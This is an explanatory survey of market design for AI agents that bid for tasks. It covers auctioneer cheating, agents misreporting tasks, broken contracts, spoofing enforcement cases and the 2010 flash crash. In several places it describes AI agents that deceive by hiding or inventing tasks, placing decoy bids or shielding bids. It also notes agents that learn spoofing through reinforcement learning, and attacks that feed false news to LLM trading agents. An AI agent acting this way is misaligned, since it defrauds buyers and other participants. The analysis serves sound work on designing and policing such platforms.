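| First-price | Yes | No | Yes |
| Second-price | Yes | Yes | No |
| Open auction, price rising (or falling, for tasks) | No | Yes | Yes |

A first-price auction is credible because the winner pays its own bid, so the auctioneer gains nothing by inventing other bids. An open auction is credible because the real bidder may quit if the auctioneer invents a bid.

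Suppose the buyer in a reverse auction values the task at 100 and believes each agent's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The price falls to 40, where B quits and only A is left. If the buyer stops there, it pays A 40 and gains 60. If it instead pretends that B is still bidding and lets the price fall to 30, A will stay in only if its cost is below 30, which is a 3 in 4 chance given that its cost is below 40. The buyer's expected gain would be 0.75 × 70 = 52.5, so it does better by being honest.

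This depends on a well-chosen ceiling. If the only rival had quit at 80, stopping would gain the buyer 20, but getting the price down to 60 by pretending the rival was still bidding would gain it 0.75 × 40 = 30 on average. With these beliefs, the best ceiling is 50, and a buyer that announces it beforehand is never tempted to pretend.

Auctioneers have used these opportunities. Akbarpour and Li report that Christie's and Sotheby's may legally call out fictitious bids, and that some online advertising platforms raised the minimum price after seeing the bids. They also quote a Connecticut auctioneer who ran second-price auctions by mail and charged a trusting elderly customer his full bid on every lot, even when it was well above the next-highest bid.

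Both formats therefore have drawbacks. An open auction needs several rounds of messages, which is too slow for some advertising auctions that must finish in milliseconds. It may also be too slow for assigning short requests to AI models. A first-price auction is quick, but the agents have to work out how far to shade their bids.

*Matching Tasks to Agents* (2026) derives the most profitable way for a buyer to assign a task by contract when agents have private information. In one version, the payment depends only on the winning agent's report, but that version may not be strategy-proof. A strategy-proof version earns an honest buyer the same profit, but its payments depend on the reports of everyone except the winner, so the winner cannot check its own payment.

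Even in a first-price auction, a middleman can cheat by misreporting the price. Akbarpour and Li describe an auctioneer who passes a seller's price on to a buyer for a 10% commission. The auctioneer can quote the buyer a higher price and keep the difference. A task platform could do the same by paying A the 35 it asked for and telling the buyer that the winning bid was 42. The buyer and A would discover this only if they compared figures.

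Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang (2025) prove in *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* that when the seller has private information about its cost, even the revenue-maximising first-price auction is no longer credible, although an open ascending auction still is. A buyer of work is in a similar position if it alone knows what the task is worth to it.

*Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets* (Lovén, Gujar et al., 2026) extends the credibility trilemma to markets in which customers compete for shared capacity. In its running example, an AI agent on a visitor's phone buys sensing, computing and reasoning services from a smart building. In the paper's test cases, an operator that inserted phantom bids raised its revenue by about 0.9% to 2.2% of the total value the market created. A subtler distortion of prices raised it by at most 0.02%. Both manipulations harmed customers by moving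 money from them to the operator, but neither reduced the total value.

Lovén and colleagues prove that an operator can restore credibility by broadcasting the bids or by using cryptographic commitments, which fix each bid before anyone can read it. Both methods also need a reliable list of participants. When they removed the check against that list, their verification program accepted the phantom bidder. An auctioneer can use false names to defeat transparency, much as a bidder can use them to defeat VCG.

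Another remedy is to give the operator none of the payments, so that it gains nothing when they rise. This fails if the operator owns any stake, however small, in a business that receives them. It also doesn't stop suppliers from understating their capacity to make their services scarcer, which can be profitable for a supplier that earns a share of the payments for those services.

Bidders that take part in thousands of auctions might be able to detect cheating statistically, depending on the reports they receive. Gans (2026), in *Soft Reserves, Learning and Bid Adjustment in Advertising Auctions*, studies platforms that call an auction second-price but sometimes charge the winner up to its own bid, as US regulators allege that Amazon did. If the platform flags each charge that equals the winner's bid, bidders can detect the practice quickly, because the winner's bid should almost never exactly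 match a rival's.

If the reports include only win rates and average charges, a bidder that always bids the same amount can't tell the two rules apart. An average charge of $8 on bids of $10 may mean that rivals bid about $8, or that they bid less and the platform raised the charge. A bidder that trusts the platform bids its value every time and never finds out. A bidder with doubts can find out by varying its bids, but the weaker its initial doubt, the more auctions it needs. The flag remedies this without revealing any rival's bid. Gans models advertisers, but a platform could give the same flag to agents that bid for tasks.

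### Misdescribed work

An agent can lie about which tasks there are, as well as about its costs and bids. *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, its application to task oriented domains* (Zlotkin and Rosenschein, 1996) studies agents that already have tasks and bargain over how to share them. In its main example, two postmen start from the same post office, exchange letters before they leave, and want to travel as little as possible. The bargaining rule chooses the division that maximises the product of their savings, each measured against the trip that postman would have made alone.

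Suppose both agents have letters for a near address, at distance 1, and for a far address, at distance 2 in another direction. Alone, each would make both round trips and travel 2 + 4 = 6. If they are honest, one takes all the letters for the near address and the other takes those for the far one. Chance decides who goes where, so each travels 3 on average.

A *hidden* task is one that an agent does not report. If the first postman hides its letter for the near address, its trip appears to be only 4. Sending the postman to the far address would then appear to save it nothing, so the rule sends it to the near one. It delivers the hidden letter there and travels 2 for certain.

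A *phantom* task is one that an agent invents. The first postman could claim to have a letter for an address 3 beyond the near one. The other postman would have to travel 8 to deliver it, which is more than its whole round alone, so it refuses. The first postman therefore keeps that letter and takes the near address on the way. Since the letter doesn't exist, it turns back after the near address and again travels only 2. The lie would have failed if the deal had required the first postman to hand the letter over.

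A *decoy* task is also invented, but the agent can produce it on demand, as a postman can by writing a letter to a friend. Decoys work even under a rule that defeats the other two lies, in which a lottery picks one postman to make the entire round. In one example, the postmen would travel 6 and 4 alone and 7 for the combined round, so they save 3 in total and each expects to save 1.5. The first postman adds a decoy that lies on its own route but makes the combined round appear to be 9. The total saving now appears to be 1, and the rule adjusts the lottery so that each seems to save 0.5 on average. When the first postman is picked, it skips the decoy and travels only 7, so its real saving averages 1.72. The other postman's average saving falls to 0.5.

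Zlotkin and Rosenschein prove that under these all-or-nothing deals, an agent never gains by hiding a task as long as doing tasks together never takes more work than doing them separately. Phantoms always carry some risk of discovery, so a heavy enough penalty deters them. An agent can still gain from decoys unless the tasks meet a stricter condition: adding a task to a larger set never adds more work than adding it to a smaller one. Database queries that share intermediate results meet this condition, but delivery rounds on a road network with loops may not. These results are for two agents, and *Lies in Multiagent Subadditive Task Oriented Domains* extends them to larger groups with a rule that divides the savings according to each agent's average contribution.

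The remedy has one agent do everything while the others stand idle, which gives up the speed of working in parallel. The theorems also concern bargaining over existing tasks, so they don't apply directly to auctions, but agents could tell the same lies there. A contractor that splits up a job and auctions the parts, as Smith's protocol allows, might leave a difficult step out of the description to attract low bids. It might invent other commitments to justify a higher price. Or it might add an unnecessary round of testing that it could actually perform if asked.

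### Broken contracts

An agent that wins a task may fail at it, and the agent usually knows more than the buyer about its chance of success. *Fault tolerant mechanism design* (Porter, Ronen and colleagues, 2008) begins with a rule that picks the agent with the highest stated chance of success and pays it a fixed amount if it succeeds. If trying costs nothing, every agent will claim to be certain of success, because the claim makes it more likely to be hired and carries no penalty.

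VCG doesn't solve this, because the buyer's benefit now depends on the agents' real abilities as well as on who gets the task. If the mechanism computed that benefit from the winner's stated chance of success, the winner could get paid more by exaggerating that chance. Porter and colleagues instead compute the benefit from whether the winner actually succeeds. Chen and colleagues later used the resulting payment rule for language models. Under this rule, a winner that fails owes the runner-up's score.

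In Porter and colleagues' example, success is worth 210 to the buyer. An agent's score is 210 times its chance of success, minus its cost.

| Agent | Cost | Chance of success | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 30 | 50% | 75 |
| E | 100 | 100% | 110 |
| F | 60 | 90% | 129 |

F wins and receives 210 − 110 = 100 if it succeeds or pays 110 if it fails, so its expected profit is 90 − 11 − 60 = 19. If D claimed to be certain of success, its score would rise to 180 and it would win instead. D would receive 81 half the time, pay 129 the other half and spend 30 on the attempt, for an average loss of 54.

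The rule also discourages an agent from taking the task and doing nothing. F would save its cost of 60 but lose 90% of 210, or 189, in expected payment.

All this assumes that agents pay their fines. If D could abandon its account after a failure, bluffing would earn it 40.5 − 30 = 10.5 on average. The auction could prevent this by making D deposit 129 before starting and keeping the deposit if D fails. But an honest agent must then deposit almost twice its cost, which shuts out small providers, and even a reliable agent sometimes loses its deposit. Porter and colleagues acknowledge that the fines may be undesirable and that they don't know how to minimise the agents' risk.

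The fines also give the buyer a motive to cheat. If F succeeds but the buyer declares the work a failure, the buyer keeps 100 and collects another 110. The deposit that protects the buyer therefore also makes the agent depend on the honesty of whoever judges the result.

The buyer can lose money when a job has several parts. Suppose the buyer gains 3 if two tasks are both completed and nothing otherwise, and each task has only one agent that can do it, at no cost. Without either agent, the buyer would gain nothing, so the rule pays each of them the full 3. The buyer pays 6 in total and loses 3. Porter and colleagues prove that no rule that is truthful, efficient and worthwhile for the agents can avoid this kind of loss in general.

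Many jobs for AI agents consist of steps that can't begin until earlier ones have succeeded, so the agents also depend on each other's honesty. In an example with two consecutive steps, a completed job is worth 20, and each step costs 1 to attempt and succeeds half the time. The second agent's contract pays it 18 if the job is completed and charges it 2 otherwise, even if the first agent's failure keeps it from starting. On average it earns 2.5. But if the first agent has exaggerated its ability and always fails, the second loses 2 every time and would have done better to claim that it couldn't do its part. Honesty is therefore an agent's best strategy only when the others are honest. Porter and colleagues prove that when the buyer's value also depends on combinations of tasks, no efficient rule that is worthwhile for the agents can make honesty best whatever the others do.

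The buyer can avoid most of these problems if it can verify each agent's actual cost after the work is done. Under Porter and colleagues' rule for this case, the buyer reimburses that cost and adds a small share of the value the whole job creates. Honest reporting is then an equilibrium, the buyer keeps almost all of the benefit, and an agent's possible loss is small. A platform that runs the agents on its own machines might be able to measure their costs, but a buyer that sees only the finished answers could not.

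An agent may also break a contract to take a better offer. Tuomas Sandholm and Victor Lesser, who wrote the 1995 extension of the Contract Net Protocol, proposed contracts that set a fee for withdrawing. Suppose agents A, B and C can do a task at costs of 30, 40 and 55, and A wins a second-price auction at a price of 40, for a profit of 10. Before A starts, another buyer offers it a job with a profit of 50, and A has time for only one of the two. If the withdrawal fee is 15, A withdraws and still earns 35. The original buyer has to hire B for 55 instead of A for 40, and the fee exactly covers the difference. If the new job offered a profit of less than 25, A would keep the original contract.

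The fee is hard to set. A fee of 2 would leave the buyer 13 worse off each time an agent withdrew, and agents could win many tasks, keep the best and drop the rest. A fee of 100 would make the contract binding in practice, so A would have to turn down the better job. If the buyer can also withdraw for a fee, both sides may sometimes want to end the contract. Each then has a reason to wait, hoping the other will withdraw first and pay.

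## Spoofing and layering in enforcement cases

A withdrawal fee suits an agent that bids in good faith and later gets a better offer. A spoofer, by contrast, plans from the start to cancel and bids only to mislead others while the bid stands. Layering is spoofing with several orders at successive prices, which makes supply or demand look deeper than it is. The best evidence of both practices comes from financial markets, where court and regulatory documents trace individual trades to the millisecond.

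### The legal definition and one full cycle

The US Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made spoofing a crime, defining it as bidding or offering "with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before ...". Prosecutors must prove that the trader intended this when placing the order, but they need not show that the price moved. The ban covers trading on exchanges and other bodies registered with the CFTC, which regulates US markets in futures (contracts to buy or sell something later at a price agreed now). A private platform where agents bid for tasks would probably fall outside the ban, although general fraud laws could still apply.

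The trader Michael Coscia used a program that spoofed in both directions. *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017), the Seventh Circuit appeals court's ruling on his conviction, describes one cycle of the program in copper futures. The prices are in the exchange's own units.

| Half of the cycle | Small order | Large orders | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling | Sell 5 contracts at 32755 | Buy at 32740, then 32745, then 32750 | Coscia sells 5 at 32755 |
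| Buying | Buy 5 contracts at 32750 | Sell 184 contracts in total, at 32770, then 32765 | Coscia buys 5 at 32750 |

The large buy orders made demand look strong just below Coscia's asking price. Other traders expected copper to rise, and someone bought his five contracts. The large sell orders then made supply look plentiful, and someone sold him five contracts for slightly less. The program cancelled the large orders as soon as the small ones had traded. The cycle took about two-thirds of a second.

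### The conviction of Michael Coscia

Coscia repeated this cycle tens of thousands of times over about ten weeks, starting in August 2011. He placed more than 450,000 large orders and made $1.4 million, or about $3 per large order. A witness from the trading firm Citadel testified that the firm lost $480 to him in 400 milliseconds, and a witness from XTX Markets thought that firm had probably lost a few hundred thousand dollars. A jury convicted Coscia of spoofing and commodities fraud in 2015, and the judge later sentenced him to three years in prison. The Seventh Circuit upheld the conviction and the sentence.

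Much of the proof of intent came from the program's design. The programmer testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy". The program cancelled the large orders after a set time, usually measured in milliseconds. It also cancelled them if any part of a large order traded, or once the small order had traded in full. The small orders had no similar cancellation rules. When CFTC investigators asked Coscia about the difference, he said he hadn't given it much thought.

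The trading records fitted the programmer's account.

| Measure | Coscia's large orders | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Share filled, Chicago Mercantile Exchange | 0.08% | 35.61% of his small orders |
| Share filled, Intercontinental Exchange | 0.5% | About 52% of his small orders |
| Share open for more than a second | 0.57% | 65% of other high-frequency traders' large orders |

Coscia argued that his orders were real because anyone could have traded against them, and that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders anyway. The court replied that the legal test is what the trader intended when placing the order. Someone who places a stop-loss order, which sells once the price reaches a certain level, wants it to trade if that happens, whereas Coscia always meant to cancel. His program also cancelled under stated conditions, but one of them was the passing of a few milliseconds, which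 was certain to happen.

### The layering case against Avalon

In 2017 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, sued Avalon FA, a trading firm based in Ukraine. The SEC (2017) alleged that Avalon had made more than $21 million in five years by layering orders for US stocks. According to *SEC Prevails in Manipulation Case*, an account of the trial on the law blog SEC Actions, Avalon cancelled its false buy orders once its genuine sell orders had traded, and then often repeated the scheme in reverse.

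The case had unusually direct evidence of intent. The SEC alleged that Avalon had advertised itself to traders as a place to layer. Avalon's broker, Lek Securities, settled before the trial and admitted that the trading was manipulative, according to the SEC's announcement after the verdict. The SEC had accused the broker of relaxing its controls against layering for Avalon's benefit. A task platform that earns a commission on every trade could have the same incentive to relax its controls.

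The jury found Avalon and its two principals liable under general laws against securities fraud, so regulators don't always need a specific ban on spoofing. The case was civil, with a lower standard of proof than Coscia's. Each defendant had to pay a $7.5 million penalty, and an appeals court upheld the judgment in June 2022 (SEC, 2022).

According to the SEC's complaint, Avalon also traded stocks at a loss from at least August 2012 to December 2015 to move the prices of related options. It made far more on the options than it lost on the stocks, and the scheme didn't depend on cancelling orders. An agent could do something similar by completing a few tasks below cost to push down a published price on which a larger contract depended.

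### JPMorgan's settlement

The largest of these cases, the CFTC's *In the Matter of JPMorgan Chase & Co* (2020), found that, from at least 2008 to 2016, many of the bank's traders in precious metals and US government bonds placed hundreds of thousands of orders they intended to cancel. The CFTC's order describes an example of layering in silver futures on December 12, 2011.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
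| 11:59:36.669 | A trader offers to sell 5 lots at $31.085 an ounce |
| 11:59:39.168 | The trader starts placing five buy orders, for 50 lots in total, at $31.075 to $31.080 |
| 11:59:39.690 | After the fourth buy order, the 5 lots begin to sell |
| 11:59:40.332 | The trader starts cancelling the buy orders |

The trader did this repeatedly that day to help a hedge fund sell 1.6 million ounces of silver.

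JPMorgan admitted the following facts in its settlement with the Department of Justice (2020). Its metals traders at first used single large decoys. In 2008, traders who joined from the bank Bear Stearns introduced layering, which was harder to detect. The traders often placed genuine orders as "iceberg" orders, which display only a small part at a time, but displayed their decoys in full. In one 50-minute period in 2012, when a client wanted to sell gold, a trader placed 71 sell orders, 94% of them icebergs, and 246 buy orders, 3% of them icebergs. About 16% of the contracts in the sell orders traded, compared with about 3% of those in the buy orders.

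JPMorgan's traders discussed their intent in writing, so no one had to infer it from such patterns. One bond trader described his method as "a little razzle dazzle to juke the algos", meaning other firms' trading programs. In January 2012 the head of the metals desk told a trader at another bank that this kind of trading was no longer allowed, but a week later the desk head was placing decoys himself.

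The $920.2 million settlement consisted of a $436.4 million penalty, $172.0 million in gains the bank gave up, and $311.7 million to compensate victims. The CFTC (2020) called the total the largest sum it had ever imposed. The Department of Justice says it deferred fraud charges for three years and a court dismissed them in March 2024 after the bank had met the terms.

The total is more than five times what JPMorgan gained. But a bank that expected the same gain and the same total payment would still profit on average if the chance of being caught were below about 19%. That calculation leaves out damage to the bank's reputation and the risk of prison for its traders.

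### Gaps in the enforcement record

Nobody knows how likely spoofing is to be detected. JPMorgan's surveillance system could not identify it effectively before 2014. After the bank installed a better one, the scheme continued despite internal alerts, questions from the exchange and the CFTC, and a complaint from one of the bank's traders. *On Detecting Spoofing Strategies in High Frequency Trading* (Tao, Day and colleagues, 2020) adds that it is usually impossible to trace in real time who is behind a trade, and that a spoofer can spread orders over several brokers and exchanges.

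The known cases are probably the more obvious ones. A compliance director testified that Coscia was the only trader examined whose small and large orders had completely different cancellation rates. A spoofer who varied order sizes and sometimes let a decoy order execute would leave a much weaker pattern. Enforcement records are therefore useful for understanding how spoofing works, but not for estimating how common it is.

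Market data alone can't fill this gap. In *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks*, Fabre and Challet (2025) trained a model on orders for two cryptocurrencies and estimated that 31% of large orders could have spoofed the market. That figure measures only the opportunity to spoof, since an honest investor's large order can move the price just as much as a decoy.

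The records also contain little information about the wider market. JPMorgan's compensation figure covers other participants' estimated losses, but not the effect on traders who became more cautious or left. Authorities accused the trader Navinder Sarao of worsening the 2010 flash crash, but in most cases the documented price movements were small and brief.

### When spoofing pays

Tao and colleagues use an example to show when a decoy is profitable. A trader wants two shares, and sellers offer one at 10, one at 11 and so on. Buying both immediately costs 21. If the trader waits, all prices will either fall by 1, making the total 19, or rise by 1, making it 23. If p is the chance of a rise, the average cost of waiting is 19 + 4p, which is also 21 when p is 50%.

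Now the trader adds a decoy offer to sell one share at 11. The extra supply makes a price rise less likely, but there is a chance q that someone accepts the decoy. The trader must then buy back a share for 1 more than the decoy earned. The average cost becomes

19 + 4p + q

If the decoy lowers p to 40% and q is 10%, the cost is 20.7, so the decoy saves 0.3. If q is 50%, the cost is 21.1, which is more than it would be without the decoy. This is why, as Fabre and Challet note, spoofers usually place decoys some distance from the best price, where they still influence others but are less likely to trade.

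Spoofing therefore works only if others see the decoy and react to it, and the spoofer can withdraw it cheaply and has another bid that gains from the reaction. Automated bidders may make the reaction more reliable. Coscia's programmer understood the decoys as a way to get other algorithms to respond, and the JPMorgan bond trader wrote with delight about how predictably other firms' computers moved their prices.

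Decoy bids don't work in a sealed auction with a single round because no other bidder sees them. Open auctions and order books make bids visible. Platforms that publish the length of a queue or the demand for each kind of agent do too, though this is less obvious.

Suppose a platform displays the total number of computing hours that buyers have requested. A provider that wants to sell five hours at 40 could use other accounts to request 50 hours at 5. Nobody would accept that price, so q is close to zero, but rivals that read only the total might think demand had jumped and raise their own prices. The provider could then sell at 40 and cancel the requests. The Korean stock exchange used to display the total volume of orders on each side of the market. According to Tao and colleagues, it stopped in 2002 to try to prevent spoofing, and instead displayed the volumes at more of the individual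 prices near the best one.

### Bid shielding

In bid shielding, a bidder in a reverse auction places a very low decoy bid to drive rivals away, then withdraws it before the close so that its own high bid wins. All the cases above concern financial markets, so the following example is hypothetical.

Agents A, B and C again have costs of 30, 40 and 55. The auction is open, each new bid must be below the current lowest, and the winner receives the amount it bid. If all three bid honestly, A would win at about 40, as before, and C would earn nothing.

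C instead opens with a bid of 95, then immediately bids 25 from a second account. A and B can't make a profit below 25, so they leave to look for other work. Just before the close, C withdraws the bid of 25. Only the bid of 95 is left, so C receives 95 and makes a profit of 40. The buyer pays more than twice the competitive price, and the work costs 55 to do instead of 30.

The decoy has to come early, because if A had already bid 70, that bid would win once C withdrew the decoy. The trick also fails if the platform reopens bidding after a late withdrawal and A is still available.

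C's main risk is that the withdrawal fails, perhaps because of a slow connection, and it has to do the work for 25 and lose 30. Since C earns nothing by bidding honestly, shielding is profitable on average as long as the chance of a failed withdrawal is below 4 in 7, or about 57%. A decoy is safer in an auction that chooses a winner only at the close than in an order book, where someone can accept it at any moment.

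### Intent in programs and language models

A law that depends on intent is easiest to apply when a person has written the plan down. Coscia's program contained explicit cancellation rules, and JPMorgan's traders left chat messages. The owner of an LLM agent might leave similar evidence in the agent's instructions, such as an instruction to bid low until rivals leave. The agent's written reasoning might also describe the plan, but it is weaker evidence because a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its bid.

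An agent may also learn to spoof without such an instruction. *TradeGauntlet* (2026) cites work by Byrd in which a trading program discovered spoofing through reinforcement learning, which rewards a program for good results. If an owner had rewarded only profit, investigators would find no rule about cancelling and perhaps no one who had intended the spoofing. They could still ask whether the owner knew about the behaviour and kept using the agent.

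When the bidder is software, investigators have the advantage of being able to run it again. They could give a copy of the agent the same auction many times and change only the likelihood that its low bid would win. A spoofing agent would withdraw the bid more often as acceptance became more likely, while an honest agent would usually leave it in place and do the work. This test needs the same version of the model and a record of what it saw, so a platform would have to require owners to keep both.

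Investigators who rely only on bid patterns could mistake genuine orders for manipulation. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) studies attacks in which an outsider publishes false information for LLM trading agents to read. If many agents respond in the same way, their genuine orders can push the price as a manipulator's would. The paper suggests that such orders could also resemble layering, although its experiments did not test this. The agents would not intend to cancel their orders, and the outsider, the only one acting dishonestly, would not have placed any.

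A platform can avoid having to judge intent by basing its rules on conduct, for example by limiting late withdrawals. Such rules are simpler to enforce, but they also punish agents that withdraw for good reasons.

### Binding bids and cancellation fees

If bids were binding, C would have to do the task for 25, and shielding would be pointless. But binding bids would also burden honest agents. For example, an agent with time for only one task might have a 50% chance of winning each of two separate auctions. If it entered both, it would have a 25% chance of winning two tasks. With binding bids, it might enter only one auction, leaving the other buyer with one fewer bidder.

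In a continuous market, binding offers also become outdated. If an agent offers an hour of computing time at 30 and demand then raises the price to 50, a fast buyer can take the hour before the offer expires. Agents would charge more to cover this risk. Binding bids would not have stopped Avalon's options scheme, because its stock trades were real.

A cancellation fee is more flexible, but a fixed fee would deter C only if it exceeded the 40 that C gains from shielding. The platform could instead charge the difference between the withdrawn bid and the price the buyer finally pays. C would then owe 95 − 25 = 70 and lose 30 overall, the same as if it had done the work for 25. But the platform would charge an honest agent by the same formula if it withdrew because its server had failed, and the agent couldn't know the amount in advance. The platform would also need a deposit, since C could otherwise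 abandon the second account without paying.

Cancellation fees are a particular problem in fast markets because they would make markets that depend on frequent price updates much more expensive to use. A charge of slightly more than $3 per cancelled order would have eliminated Coscia's average profit. But if a legitimate trader cancels 98 of every 100 orders, a $3 charge adds $147 to the cost of each order that trades.

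### Sealed bids in batches

If bids are hidden, other bidders can't see a decoy and react to it. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) proposed frequent batch auctions, which Aldridge (2026) describes in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*. The exchange collects sealed orders for a short interval, treats them as simultaneous and clears them at a single price. Suppose sellers offer an hour of computing time at 30, 40 and 55, and buyers bid 60, 45 and 35. The two highest bids can be matched with the two lowest offers, so two hours trade at one price between 40 and 45.

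Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed batch auctions to solve a different problem, the race for speed in continuous markets. When news changes the value of something in a continuous market, the fastest trader can accept outdated offers before their owners cancel them, so firms spend heavily on speed to keep up with each other. In a batch auction, arriving a microsecond earlier brings no advantage.

The same design hinders spoofing, because nobody can see or react to a decoy order during the interval, and any decoy not canceled by the end may trade. But if the exchange publishes unfilled orders after each batch, a decoy could still influence the next one. Sealed bids also bring back the problem of trusting the auctioneer.

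The other drawback is delay. Aldridge points out that no new price can form between batches, and that even the most urgent traders wait half an interval on average. Taiwan's stock exchange used batch auctions until 2020. When it switched to continuous trading, liquidity and price efficiency improved significantly for small and medium-sized companies, though individual investors in smaller stocks lost more to faster traders. A five-second interval would hardly matter for a programming task that takes an hour, but it would be a long wait for a chatbot's reply. A short interval may also attract only one bid for a specialised task.

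A batch auction also has to set its price from its own bids. Aldridge reports that European regulators found 99.9% of the orders in periodic auctions were tied to reference prices from other markets. If a task platform cleared sealed bids at a price copied from an open order book, a spoofer could still change what the platform's agents earned by manipulating that book. JPMorgan's bond traders did something similar, placing decoy orders on one trading platform and genuine orders on another.

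## Analyses of the 2010 flash crash

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, US share prices fell by 5% to 6% in under five minutes and recovered most of the loss within half an hour, although no news explained either movement. This is the best-known flash crash, a fall in prices within minutes that mostly reverses soon afterwards and is caused by how traders interact rather than by news. Spoofing was one suspected cause, but the official account doesn't assume that anyone broke the law. Researchers who study AI agents cite the crash as an example of how many automated decisions, each acceptable by itself, can together cause a failure.

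### The events of May 6

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies and trades on an electronic order book at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). Staff of the CFTC and the SEC released the official account in September 2010, and it is among the documents in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010). Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) quote the account's main findings in *The Flash Crash*.

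At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shares against a fall in the market. In *The Flash Crash*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) identify the company as Waddell & Reed. Its algorithm was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes. According to the official report, the company had once needed more than five hours to sell as many contracts using methods that did consider price and time.

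At first there were enough buyers. Some were investors who wanted to keep the contracts, and some were high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell many times a minute and hold very little for long. Others were arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets. The arbitrageurs bought E-mini contracts while selling the shares in the index, or SPY, a fund that tracks it. This spread the selling from Chicago to the stock market.

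| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32:00 | The algorithm starts selling |
| 2:41:00 | Prices begin to fall steeply |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade more than 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings |
| 2:45:28 | Fewer than 1,050 contracts' worth of buy orders remain, under 1% of the morning's level, and the CME's system halts trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price stabilises |
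| 3:08:00 | The E-mini is almost back to its level before the drop |

The official report compares the trading at 2:45 to a game of hot potato. The fast traders were mostly trading with each other, so volume was enormous but hardly any contracts reached someone who wanted to keep them.

Some individual stocks reached their most extreme prices after the E-mini had started to recover. Shares in the consulting company Accenture traded at $39.98 at 2:46, at one cent at 2:49 and at $39.51 by 2:50, while Apple briefly traded at almost $100,000. These prices came from placeholder quotes. Some dealers had to quote a price at all times, and when they didn't want to trade, they quoted one that they expected nobody to accept. Once the serious orders had gone, automatic orders to trade at any price were filled at these placeholder prices.

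Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 stocks and funds took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. The exchanges cancelled these trades after the market closed. That protected people whose automatic orders had sold their shares for pennies, but it could hurt traders who had bought during the crash. For example, if a trader bought a $40 share for $15 and resold it for $30, the exchange would cancel the purchase, which was 62.5% below the earlier price, but not the sale, which was only 25% below. The trader would then have to buy another share at $40 to deliver it for $30, losing $10 instead of making $15. A trader who foresees this has a reason not to buy during the next crash, when the market needs buyers.

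### How resales can speed up selling

Kyle (2014), in *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*, describes how the hot-potato trading could have sped up the large sale. The algorithm sold in proportion to trading volume, so when fast traders resold the contracts they had just bought from it, the added volume made it sell more.

A simple model shows how strong this loop can be. Suppose everyone else trades 10,000 contracts a minute, and each contract that the algorithm sells changes hands n times within the minute, counting the first sale. Total volume in minute t is then

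Vₜ = 10,000 + n × 0.09 × Vₜ₋₁

The table gives the number of contracts the algorithm sells in each minute, starting from a volume of 10,000.

| Minute | n = 1 (no resales) | n = 5 | n = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| 2 | 981 | 1,305 | 1,872 |
| 3 | 988 | 1,487 | 2,922 |
| 4 | 989 | 1,569 | 4,056 |

Without resales, the algorithm's selling settles at 989 contracts a minute. If each contract changes hands five times, the rate settles at about 1,640. If each changes hands more than about 11 times (1 divided by 0.09), the rate keeps rising, because every contract the algorithm sells leads it to sell more than one in the next minute. An algorithm that sold a fixed 900 contracts a minute would not create this loop, however often others resold them.

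The real algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the halt, or roughly 2,700 a minute. If it was keeping to its target of 9% of trading volume, the whole market was trading about 30,000 contracts a minute. Much of that trading would have happened without the algorithm, since traders were already nervous that day, so it is hard to tell how much of the selling came from the feedback loop.

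The model also leaves out price. Faster selling lowers the price only if buyers are running out, and the effect depends on how the seller places its orders. An order to sell immediately at the best available price uses up waiting buy orders, whereas an offer at a stated price waits for a buyer. The market data company Nanex argued that the algorithm only made offers at a stated price. According to Kirilenko and colleagues, later researchers who had the seller's own records found that about half its orders were of each kind.

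### Explanations from different data

Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every E-mini trade from May 3 to May 6, including the accounts on each side. They sorted more than 15,000 accounts by behaviour. They classed accounts as intermediaries if they traded often but kept their holdings close to zero. They called the 16 busiest intermediaries High Frequency Traders and the rest Market Makers.

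The two groups of intermediaries together never held more than about 6,000 contracts. While the price was falling, long-term investors sold about 34,000 more contracts than other long-term investors bought. The intermediaries could pass contracts along but not absorb this excess. Most of it went to a group that Kirilenko and colleagues call Opportunistic Traders, many of whom were probably arbitrageurs selling shares at the same time.

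The High Frequency Traders also behaved as usual. The relationship between their trades and price movements was statistically the same during the fall as on the three days before, while the Market Makers' pattern changed. The High Frequency Traders bought a little as the price fell, then sold about 2,000 contracts shortly before the halt, which coincided with a further sharp drop. So a program can help cause a crash by doing what it does on any other day, and testing it in a calm market may not reveal a problem.

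These records contain only completed trades, so they omit any decoy orders that were cancelled. They also cover only one exchange, so they can't show what was happening between exchanges. They don't independently support the official report, which drew on an early version of the same analysis. Kirilenko and colleagues avoid claims about cause because prices and holdings influence each other.

David Easley, Marcos López de Prado and Maureen O'Hara (2011) looked at how one-sided the trading was. Dealers lose money when the people trading with them know more than they do, and a long run of sales with few purchases may be a sign of this. The three economists divided trading into blocks of equal volume, estimated how much of each block came from eager buyers and how much from eager sellers, and averaged the imbalance over many blocks. A block of 1,000 contracts with 700 sales and 300 purchases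 has an imbalance of 400 ÷ 1,000, or 0.4. They found abnormally high values in the hours before the crash and argued that dealers had withdrawn because the flow of orders had become "toxic". If the economists were right, an exchange could watch the measure and act before a crash.

Torben Andersen and Oleg Bondarenko disputed this in *VPIN and the Flash Crash* (2014). They found that the measure, VPIN, peaked after the crash, not before it, and predicted short-run volatility poorly. Its limited predictive power came mainly from its mechanical link to trading volume, which people can observe directly. Part of the problem is that VPIN relies on price changes to classify volume as buying or selling. When the price falls, more of the volume is counted as selling, so a high value may only mean that the price has already been falling. Easley and colleagues published a rejoinder, but VPIN is at best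 a disputed warning sign, and a task platform would have little reason to copy it.

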